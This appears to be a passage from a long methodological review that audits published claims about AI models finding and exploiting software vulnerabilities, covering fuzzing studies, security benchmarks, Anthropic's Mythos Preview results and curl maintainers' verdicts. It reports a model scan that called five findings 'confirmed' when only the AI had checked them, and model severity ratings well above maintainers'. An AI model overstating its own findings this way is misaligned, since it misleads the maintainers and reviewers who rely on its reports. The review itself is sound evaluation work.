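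In a larger follow-up, *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 150 of the 289 fuzzing papers they found at leading conferences from 2018 to 2023. Although the 2018 advice was by then well known, 63% of the papers used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. In 55%, at least one experiment had fewer than ten runs.

Some papers did run a statistical test, but on so few runs that it had little chance of finding a significant difference. The usual choice, the Mann-Whitney U test, uses only the order of the results. With three runs per tool, a two-sided test can never reach the customary 5% threshold, even if every run of one tool beats every run of the other by a wide margin. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of those separate the tools completely, so the lowest possible p-value is 10%, as with Vidoc's clean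 split. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, and more where the expected difference is small.

They also checked 339 CVE numbers that 35 of the papers had claimed as evidence of real-world impact. About 43% were for valid bugs that maintainers had fixed or acknowledged. Maintainers had ignored another 20%, and 11% were invalid. The remaining 26% were not yet public, so the true share of fixed or acknowledged bugs may be higher. Among the CVEs the auditors could see, it was 58%. Either way, a CVE number alone is weaker evidence than a maintainer's fix.

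Finally, the auditors tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. They had picked these papers because something had caught their attention, so the failure rate doesn't apply to the whole field. The individual failures are instructive all the same:

- MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for memory exhaustion, found the claimed crashes in one program only when the testers reproduced an artificially low memory limit, which the paper hadn't mentioned.
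- FuzzJIT reported covering up to 33% more code than its rival. The auditors measured between 2% and 12% less, and suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of the rival.
- DARWIN chose its next steps by a method modelled on evolution. When the auditors replaced that method with random choices, they found no significant difference.

The DARWIN check is the most important one for the Mythos dispute. AISLE attributes its results to the scaffold, and Anthropic attributes its own largely to the model. Each can test its explanation by replacing one part and keeping the rest the same. Fort did part of this for a later post, *System Over Model*, by running one scanner with six models.

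### What "Chasing Shadows" adds about language models

Evertz and colleagues found nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security, including several that fuzzing doesn't have. The most common, and the easiest to avoid, was a model description too vague to identify the exact version. This occurred in 53 of the papers, none of which acknowledged the problem. Across all nine pitfalls, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases that the reviewers found.

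The model version can change a result substantially. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful posts, whose model was described only as "GPT-4", with three versions from that family. One caught 82% of the hateful posts, another 62% and the third 41%. Because it is unclear which Claude model David and Gervais tested, a replication could get a different result by using another one.

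Another pitfall is cutting off the input, which can remove the lines that contain the bug. Of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities, eight used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens at a time. In three standard collections of vulnerable code, 49% of the functions are longer than that. Current models can read far more, but a scaffold that trims files to save money can recreate the problem without anybody noticing.

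The audit's findings on data leakage are less alarming than its headline count suggests. The reviewers judged that 47 of the 72 papers had leakage or probably did, but in most of those cases they inferred it because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. When they gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from a well-known collection of vulnerabilities, no model completed any of them. Models evidently don't memorise everything that is public. But a model that can't recite a fix might still have learned from an article about it, so testing on bugs published after the training cut-off is the better protection.

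### A reporting checklist

Cost per confirmed finding is more useful than the cost per run or per scan that testers usually report. It is the total cost of computing, including failed runs, and reviewing, divided by the number of bugs that someone with authority over the code accepted.

Reviewing a model's reports can cost more than running the model. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes per report, reviewing costs about $2,500 for the one true finding in a thousand functions with the model that has 90% specificity, and nearly $17,000 at 33% specificity.

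Anthropic's figures allow only half of this calculation. The company spent roughly $10,000 on FFmpeg, or about $3,300 for each of the three further bugs that the project had fixed by the time of the April post. The cost per fixed bug will have fallen as FFmpeg fixed more of them. It excludes what Anthropic paid its human reviewers, which Carlini and colleagues don't report.

| Item | What to publish |
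|---|---|
| Claim and success rule | Both in writing, with a date before the first run |
| Model | Exact version, date of access, reasoning and randomness settings, and any compression of an open-weight model |
| Set-up | Full prompts, tools, limits on time and turns, and the number of set-ups tried beforehand |
| Code shown | Version of the software, files or lines supplied, any trimming, and whether the bug was public before training ended |
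| Runs | Number per model and per bug, with the reason for choosing it |
| Results | Successes for each bug separately, with exact 95% intervals; refusals, empty replies and technical failures in their own columns |
| Repaired code | The same prompt, number of runs and success rule as for the vulnerable code, with scores by pair |
| Ordinary code | Number of functions sampled, number of alarms, and what a person found on checking them |
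| Grading | Verdict and explanation scored separately, by whom, whether blind, and how often two graders agreed |
| Proof | Number of findings with an input that crashes the vulnerable version and not the repaired one, under normal settings |
| Bug count | One bug per repair, with duplicates removed |
| Cost | Computing and review hours for the whole test, and cost per confirmed finding, with the name of whoever confirmed it |
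| Raw material | Every reply, including the failures, except where it would help an attacker against software still awaiting a fix |

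## What have outsiders found by re-running or auditing published benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Outsiders can often check a benchmark result more easily than a showcase result, because the tasks are public and any available model can attempt them. A score depends on the model, the scaffold, the tasks and the scoring rule. Independent checks have corrected published scores in both directions. Some found that a poor scaffold had made models look weak, and others found flaws in the tasks or scoring rule that could make models look strong.

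### Meta's exploitation test, with tools

In April 2024, Meta researchers published *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), a suite of security tests. In some, a model must exploit memory errors in small, artificially generated programs. The models did badly, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests, in which a program writes past the end of a memory area. The researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

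Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, argued that the method was to blame. Meta had given the model a whole source file and asked for a single string that would break the program, without letting it write out any reasoning or test its answer. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold named Naptime, which let the model reason at length and use a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt, and software checked each solution automatically.

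They also re-ran Meta's own prompt, with one attempt and with 20, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying more often. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption, with a crash detector | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
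| The same, after removing an easy solution | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, giving the model tools and room to reason raised its score from 0.02 to 0.71 with a single attempt. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20, and every solution was partial and earned half marks. The model was the same throughout, so the low score was mostly due to Meta's scaffold.

Naptime's tools account for only part of the reported gain on memory corruption. Glazunov and Brand announced a rise in the top score from 0.24 to 0.76, but the two scores come from different models. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.76, had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also added the crash detector AddressSanitizer, which alone doubled the model's score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. With the detector on in both set-ups, Naptime's tools added only 0.04 on a single attempt, though they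 helped much more over 20 attempts.

Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the generated programs crashed on any unexpected character, which gave the models a much easier solution than Meta had intended. Without that shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They published both sets of results, though the summary at the top of their post still has the higher score.

Low scores from the weaker models can have different causes. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.21 on buffer overflows with Naptime and 20 attempts, hardly better than the 0.19 it got with Meta's prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26, but adding one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it raised its score to 0.72, so its low score was evidently due more to the missing instruction than to a lack of skill. Glazunov and Brand expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report trying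 it.

Google sells a rival to GPT-4, so the team deserves credit for reporting that an OpenAI model got the best headline scores. Glazunov and Brand were also modest about what the scores meant, because each challenge always contains a bug and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of real security research is deciding where to look. Naptime later became Big Sleep, which found a vulnerability in a widely used open-source project. The developers still thought that a fuzzer built for that target would probably be at least as effective, according to their post, which Hasnain quotes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

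### A high-school hacking test, solved

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, players break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *InterCode* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 of the challenges, and it solved 24, or about 30%. By September 2024, a more elaborate scaffold named EnIGMA had solved 72 of the 100.

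*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported solving 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. The paper comes from Palisade Research, which presses for stronger testing of dangerous AI capabilities, so a high score supports the group's case. The scaffold was fairly ordinary. It showed the model its full history of commands, installed the tools that models had tried to use, and required replies in a fixed format. The model, GPT-4o, wrote down its reasoning before each command and had 30 turns instead of 10. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied a plan partway through, and the agent had up to five attempts at each task.

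The rise from 29% to 95% reflects several changes, including the model and the number of attempts. GPT-4o and o1-preview are newer than Gemini 1.0. In Palisade's re-run of the basic ten-step scaffold, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 53 with ten.

Turtayev and colleagues also excluded 15 tasks, because 12 needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed a model that could read images, and one had an answer that no longer worked. Models can't be expected to solve these, but excluding them raises the percentage. If all 15 counted as failures, Palisade's score would be 81%. EnIGMA's 72 solved tasks would be 85% of Palisade's 85 if none of them were among the 15 excluded. The advantage of Palisade's scaffold over EnIGMA is therefore smaller than the gap between 95% and 72%.

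Turtayev and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of their set-up at a time. The score fell from 81 tasks to between 71 and 79, so no single part explains the result. Switching from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered the score most, by ten tasks, and dropping the fixed reply format lowered it by eight. Every variant kept the five attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the retries contributed. The team also spent weeks improving the scaffold on the same tasks they used to score it, rather than on a separate practice set, so some of the 95% may reflect a scaffold fitted to these particular tasks.

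The agents may also have memorised some answers, because they occasionally submitted flags from other tasks. Turtayev and colleagues tested for this by asking an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which the researchers took as a sign that the tasks were simple. They call the evidence inconclusive but think the training data included part of the benchmark. Even if the full agent solved all nine tasks, leaving them out would barely change its result, which would become 72 of 76. Memorised flags therefore can't explain most of the score, though a model may also remember how to solve a puzzle without remembering its flag.

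Leading models have since saturated harder tests too. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional competitions. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was tested on in each of ten trials, and judged the benchmark no longer informative about leading models. The company had also found that its own grading had marked some correct answers wrong, an error that no change of scaffold would have fixed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, it did not include Cybench among its five main cyber evaluations. InterCode-CTF is still useful for weaker models, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) used it to test small models that run on local machines.

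### Four disputed entries in EVMbench

OpenAI released EVMbench on 18 February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 smart contract audits. Agents have to detect, repair or exploit the vulnerabilities. In the original results, the best agent detected 45.6% of the vulnerabilities and exploited 72.2% of a smaller set.

Within two weeks, OpenZeppelin (2026) published an audit of the benchmark. The company sells smart-contract audits and ended the post by promising news of its own AI security work. It ran no models, so its findings concern only the benchmark.

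OpenZeppelin's first objection is that the models had probably seen the answers. Most of the audit reports became public in 2024 and 2025, and OpenZeppelin says the training data ends in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. EVMbench blocks web access during the test and includes a marker string so that developers can exclude it from future training data, but neither measure affects reports a model has already read. OpenZeppelin inferred the exposure from these dates and did not show that any model had memorised a report. Evertz and colleagues found no recitation of memorised material when they tested seven models on another well-known collection.

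The second objection comes from OpenZeppelin's review of the audits dated after August 2025, which found four entries rated high severity whose attacks, in OpenZeppelin's assessment, do not work. One attack depends on getting an enormous number by subtracting too much from a balance, but the contract's programming language cancels the whole transaction instead. Another depends on cancelling the same order twice to get two refunds, but the first cancellation erases a field that the second one needs. Such disputes are easier to resolve than disagreements about severity because anyone can run the attack to see whether it works.

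On an invalid entry, an agent loses a mark for correctly judging the code safe and gains one for reporting an impossible attack. OpenZeppelin argues that four such entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard.

Removing the four disputed entries would have a limited effect on scores, and could raise or lower them. In a later re-run, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 57 of the 120 vulnerabilities, or 47.5%. Its score would fall to 45.7% if it had received credit for all four entries, and rise to 49.1% if it had missed them all. Eleven set-ups in the same re-run detected between 30 and 35 vulnerabilities, so removing four entries could easily change their order, but it could not erase Opus 4.6's lead of 12.

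OpenZeppelin's audit does not give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the company chose the entries it reviewed by date, and all four disputed entries come from software for one blockchain, Tempo. If each of the 120 entries came with an attack shown to work, there would be no need to estimate the rate.

### The same tasks, then real thefts

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) re-ran the benchmark with 26 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting. It used the original 120 vulnerabilities, including the disputed entries. Peng, Wu and Zhou work at Zhejiang University and BlockSec, another company that sells blockchain security.

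Peng and colleagues' best detection score, 47.5%, is close to the original 45.6%. The exploitation scores differ much more. GPT-5.3-Codex led OpenAI's results with 72.2% but scored between 41% and 50% in the re-run, depending on how much reasoning it did. Peng and colleagues treat this mainly as a change of leader, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%, but a fall of more than 20 points for the same model on the same tasks deserves more attention. The researchers used the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and acknowledge that it may not always serve exactly the version it advertises.

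Chance may also have affected the results, because Peng and colleagues ran most set-ups only once. GPT-5.2's exploitation scores suggest how large the random variation could be. The model scored 37.5% with low reasoning effort, 16.7% with medium, 23.6% with high and 29.2% with the highest. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that more reasoning hurts, but the scores rise again after medium effort, which looks at least as much like noise. A single run on 16 tasks is too little data to tell whether reasoning effort or chance caused the differences.

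The results about scaffolds could also be due to chance. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, beat the vendor's own in five of six comparisons on detection, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. If each comparison were a coin toss, OpenCode would win at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Differences between scaffolds may explain some of the gaps between models in the original ranking, but the result needs repeating.

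To test for contamination, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent for the models' training data. Opus 4.6, the best model, found the vulnerability in 13 of 20, or 65%. Its score shows no sign of the sharp drop we would expect if it had relied heavily on memorised reports. The comparison with the original scores is loose, because each new incident involves a single vulnerability that a thief had already found and used. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 37.5% to 30%, while the Chinese model GLM-5 rose from 21% to 43%, but with about 20 incidents per model, these shifts are weak evidence about any one model.

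Opus 4.6's total excludes two incidents because of timeouts or grading failures. Counting them as misses would give it 13 of 22, level with GPT-5.3-Codex.

In the exploitation test, five agents each attempted all 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The conditions were harsher than EVMbench's. Each agent had six hours, no hints and a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft, and its transactions had to leave the attacker with more money than before. Zero successes in 22 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 15% for any one agent. Peng and colleagues chose incidents whose exploits can be reproduced in isolation, but they don't describe running a known working exploit through their grader, which would have ruled out a fault in the test.

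They conclude that the result directly contradicts OpenAI's view that discovery is the main bottleneck. That conclusion is too strong, because agents in this test had to find the vulnerability as well as exploit it. But the same models found up to 65% of the vulnerabilities when finding them was their only task, so something after discovery must have stopped many of the attempts. Re-running the test with agents told where the vulnerability is would show how many. In the original benchmark, such hints raised GPT-5.2's exploitation score from 62.5% to 95.8%.

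The zero score on the 22 thefts limits how far EVMbench's exploitation scores generalise, but it doesn't show that those scores were wrong, because the thefts are a new test. The result also applies only to models released by February 2026. Both the original benchmark and the re-run count the vulnerabilities an agent finds without penalising false alarms, so an agent could raise its detection score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this. They recommend that security firms combine agents with human experts who track recent attacks, a service that BlockSec is well placed to sell because it keeps a public archive of such attacks.

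### Firefox without its two easiest bugs

Outsiders could not run Mythos Preview on Anthropic's Firefox test, but they could re-analyse the figures. The often-quoted success rate of 72.4% counts only full code execution, in which the model reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. In another 11.6% of runs, the model achieved partial control, which the system card defines as a controlled crash and which earns half a mark.

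Anthropic also published a second version of the test without the crashes from the two bugs behind almost every success. The percentages for both versions are in the card's charts. *Firefox 147*, an independent summary of the test, lists them as follows:

| Model | All bugs: full code execution | All bugs: full or partial | Two bugs removed: full code execution | Two bugs removed: full or partial |
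|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

In a benchmark of 50 separate tasks, two easy ones can add at most four percentage points to the average. Two easy bugs mattered far more here because the model could look through all 50 crash categories, whichever one a run began from, and it nearly always settled on those two. A good model could therefore pass almost every run, and the pass rate shows little about how it would do on the other 48.

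flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* made the fall from 72.4% to 4.4% its main evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, and the Greek newspaper Ta Nea was among those that passed the comparison on. The figures are right. They also leave out the last column of the table, where Mythos Preview's rate hardly changes. Without the two bugs, the model still gained some control in 85.2% of runs but could rarely turn it into full code execution. Using Anthropic's own marks, with half a point for partial control, its average falls from 0.78 to 0.45. That is a large drop, but much smaller than the one from 72.4% to 4.4%.

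flyingpenguin goes further and calls Mythos Preview indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 once the two bugs are gone. On full code execution, the percentages correspond to 11 successes against 2, assuming 250 runs each. If the models were equally good and the runs independent, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The runs probably weren't independent, since they drew on the same few bugs, so that comparison alone is not conclusive. But including partial control, the gap is 85.2% against 12.0%, and no reasonable analysis would call those the same.

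Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two easy bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had identified these bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone. An easy item can therefore lower a weaker model's score while raising a stronger one's, which exaggerates the gap between them.

An attacker needs only one usable bug, so the 72.4% is relevant to software that still contains an easy one. The 4.4% is closer to what to expect once defenders have fixed the easiest bugs, though it is a pessimistic estimate because Anthropic removed the bugs with which its model had succeeded. Anthropic could show both by publishing a success rate for each bug from the runs it already has.

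## Do large bug counts hold up when others check them?

Benchmarks test models on known bugs. A vendor's total of new bugs is harder to check because a person has to verify each one. Anthropic has published growing totals for Mythos Preview and its successors since April 2026. Most of the findings that others examined were real bugs, but many were less serious than the model had rated them, and maintainers did not always consider them vulnerabilities.

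### A projection from 198 reports

In April, Anthropic projected that it had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity, based on 198 reviewed reports. According to Carlini and colleagues, the contractors who reviewed those reports gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The projection assumes that the remaining findings are equally good.

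Sampling error is a minor problem with 198 reports, since the 95% interval around 89% runs from about 84% to 93%. The projection depends much more on how Anthropic chose the reports. It works if the 198 resemble the rest, as they would if Anthropic had drawn them at random from everything the model rated high or critical. Carlini and colleagues write that they sent the most severe bugs to the human reviewers, and they don't describe a random draw. That order makes sense for getting dangerous bugs fixed, but the most severe reports may also be the clearest, and agreement could be lower among the rest.

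The contractors worked for Anthropic, and Carlini and colleagues don't mention whether the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own. A reviewer who has already seen a rating is likely to give a similar one.

### Why 89% became 62.4%

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical.

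The 89% and 62.4% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a decline. The 89% is the share of reviewed reports on which a contractor chose the same severity level as the model, whatever that level was. The 62.4% is the share of the model's high and critical ratings that reviewers confirmed. Suppose a model rates 80 bugs as low and 20 as high, and reviewers agree with all the low ratings but only 9 of the high ones. They agree with the model on 89% of the bugs but confirm only 45% of the high ratings.

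Even so, some of the fall is probably real. If most of the April reports were of bugs the model rated high or critical, as Anthropic's description of its process suggests, then reviewers upheld about nine in ten of those ratings in April and about six in ten in May. A bug that doesn't exist also has no severity, so at most 2% of the 198 April reports can have been false, compared with 9.4% in May, unless Anthropic removed false reports before calculating the April figures.

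Anthropic applied the May rate of 62.4% to 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. About 1,100 of these had passed review. The other 2,800 were extrapolated from 4,450 findings still awaiting review. The total is still in the thousands, so the April claim held up in its first check, but most of that total is a projection.

The 90.6% figure is weak evidence about the full 23,019 candidates. By Help Net Security's count, the outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of any severity, so at most about 150 of them came from the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low. (The same article says 281 projects were scanned, but 281 is the number that had received reports.) Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before anyone has sorted it, so a headline that says Mythos found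 23,019 vulnerabilities is wrong by Anthropic's own definition.

Anthropic's total of more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities is even harder to check. In its May update, Anthropic first attributes them to itself and about 50 partners together, then later to the partners alone. If Anthropic's own findings are included, the model's estimates for open-source code could make up more than half of the total. Cloudflare's share is more informative. It found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare can judge which bugs matter because it owns the code, but readers have only Anthropic's summary of its assessment.

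### More reviews, few patches

The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's update, Help Net Security, and a mailing-list message that quotes Anthropic's dashboard as it was at the time (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The later figures come from the dashboard as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
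| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reports the firms judged real rose as they worked down the list, whereas it should have fallen if they had begun with the strongest reports. This gives some support for extrapolating to the findings they haven't reached, at least on whether the bugs are real. The support is limited because the November figures include findings by newer models, so they no longer describe Mythos Preview alone.

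Anthropic's true positive rate uses a generous definition of "real". It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they need an attacker whom the project doesn't try to defend against. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' judgement because the maintainers' verdicts come later, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. The rate also doesn't cover most of the reports maintainers receive from Anthropic, because it sent 63% of them directly, without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them.

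Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a June post, found it weird that maintainers had fixed almost none of the bugs and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In May, Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get to fix a bug, some fixes appear without an announcement, and maintainers are overloaded.

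The 90-day window doesn't explain why most of the early reports have no recorded fix. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and all of them were past the window by late August. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those reports, fewer than 40% of them would have a fix, and some of the patches must be for later reports. The true share may be a little higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. The remaining explanations are that fixes went unrecorded, maintainers were overloaded, or the bugs were too minor for volunteers to spend time on. The dashboard can't separate these, although the last would be evidence against the severity ratings.

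### Maintainers rate severity lower still

Anthropic calls the six firms independent, but it hired them. Even so, they rated 31% of the real bugs in the May sample below the "high" level that the model had given them, and maintainers seem to have been stricter.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's severe ratings. In May, the firms had agreed with 69% of Claude's severe ratings on real bugs. The two samples differ, and Garrity doesn't give the size of his, so the gap between firms and maintainers is only suggestive. The gap between Claude and the maintainers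 is too wide for these sampling problems to explain.

A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and many projects don't write one for a minor bug, so the full set of findings might look worse for Claude than Garrity's comparison does. He suspects that the model rates severity generically, without the instructions a specialist would have written.

Garrity also doubts the true positive rate, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This argument is weaker, since Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, including when it edits the details and the finding gets a new cryptographic fingerprint. His other complaint is harder to answer. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger, and outsiders could not audit the 421 because they had no way to list them.

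### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

The fullest public verdict from a maintainer concerns curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, but the access kept being delayed. Someone else eventually ran the model on curl and sent him a report, which he received on 6 May 2026.

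The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. Stenberg found the word amusing, since only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fifth was just a bug. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms, and the developers began to fix those they agreed with.

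Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems than earlier AI tools had, or more advanced ones, and he attributed the excitement mainly to marketing. He added that his finding covered only one codebase and that the model might be much better on others.

The comparison with earlier tools is not fair, as Stenberg partly acknowledges. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE's system and two other AI scanners, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Those tools had easier bugs to find and most of a year to find them, while Mythos Preview had one scan. Nobody has published how many scans the earlier tools ran, so it is unclear whether they found more vulnerabilities per scan than the one Mythos Preview found.

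How the scan was run also matters. The report describes reading the source with several sub-agents, then checking each candidate against the source again. It doesn't mention running curl to test the candidates, which was an important part of Anthropic's own scaffold. Its first page says curl is so thoroughly tested that finding anything in the most heavily used code is unlikely, and Stenberg notes that the scan found nothing there. That expectation might lead an agent to stop looking sooner, though one scan isn't enough to tell whether that happened here.

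curl still had vulnerabilities to find after Stenberg's post, although many readers concluded that little was left. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, recalls that countless people responded to the post by repeating, correctly, that curl is among the most scrutinized code in existence. The next release, in June, fixed eighteen vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg lists four of them as medium severity, and in his weekly letter of 26 June he credits AISLE with reporting six of the eighteen.

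At least two memory-safety bugs (bugs in which a program misuses its own memory) that other people reported later appear to have been in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, although the report had claimed zero such vulnerabilities. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* describes one in every version from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, the last release before the June one, and OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-10536* credits Joshua Rogers of AISLE with finding it. curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) describes another, present since version 7.44.0, which a different researcher reported in August. Both are low-severity bugs in rarely used features. They show that the scan was not exhaustive, but not that another model would have done better with one scan of the same code.

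### Forty-five more in November

Anthropic had more success with curl in the autumn. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory-safety bug she had found with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new service for scanning open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, Stenberg calls the bug one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could run its own code on a machine that was uploading data to it. The curl team confirmed the bug within hours, rated it high severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the first scan missed this bug too.

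After curl joined the service, an automated email on 5 November announced 45 security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. The maintainers worked through all of them:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed repair would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

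These results help explain how Anthropic can report 94% true positives while maintainers complain about inflated counts. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but says they far too readily classify bugs as vulnerabilities. He calls the findings trivial and says curl may reconsider taking part if later batches look the same.

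The two episodes don't establish a trend. One vulnerability in five is 20% and five in 45 is 11%, but the 95% interval for the second rate (4% to 24%) lies entirely within the interval for the first (0.5% to 72%). The model may also have changed. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model the scanner uses, so the November result is evidence about a service rather than about Mythos Preview. The curl project had also fixed hundreds more bugs between the two scans.

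By November, curl had also decided to raise its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, and it now treats far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs more often. If the old threshold would have counted a third of the 36 ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, the confirmed share would have been 38% instead of 11%. Stenberg compares the 11% unfavourably with the average for reports in 2026, but curl judged most of those by the old standard. The team could measure the effect by re-rating a sample of this spring's low-severity reports under the new rules.

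Maintainers have an interest in the outcome too. Every accepted vulnerability means a CVE number, an advisory and work for everybody who installs curl, and Stenberg describes a team close to its limits. He writes that he intends to decline more reports of bugs that don't hurt any users. This doesn't make the verdicts wrong, but it is a reason to make them public, as curl has done. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that low- and medium-severity reports are now open issues, and it invites anyone who disagrees with a rating to argue for a different one. Few of the other verdicts on Anthropic's findings are as easy to check.

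### A count depends on the project's rules

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends on what the project promises to protect, and a scanner can learn that only if someone has written it down. Nesbitt (2026), in *not a security issue*, ran two or so other AI scanners on curl the day after Stenberg's May post. The scanners read curl's disclosure policy, which lists sixteen kinds of problem that the project doesn't regard as security issues, and downgraded their findings to match. One scanner crashed curl with a very long configuration file but filed this as an ordinary bug, because an attacker who controls that file can already do worse. Nesbitt gives no totals and doesn't name the tools. Still, his account shows that the same model could report 45 vulnerabilities or a handful on the same code, depending on whether it applies the policy.

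The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, tried this on a larger scale in August. It scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5. For many of them, the projects had first written a threat model, which describes what they trust and what they defend. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026), scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one. The foundation reports few false positives and some critical vulnerabilities, but it gives no counts, and the projects were still assessing the findings they had received.

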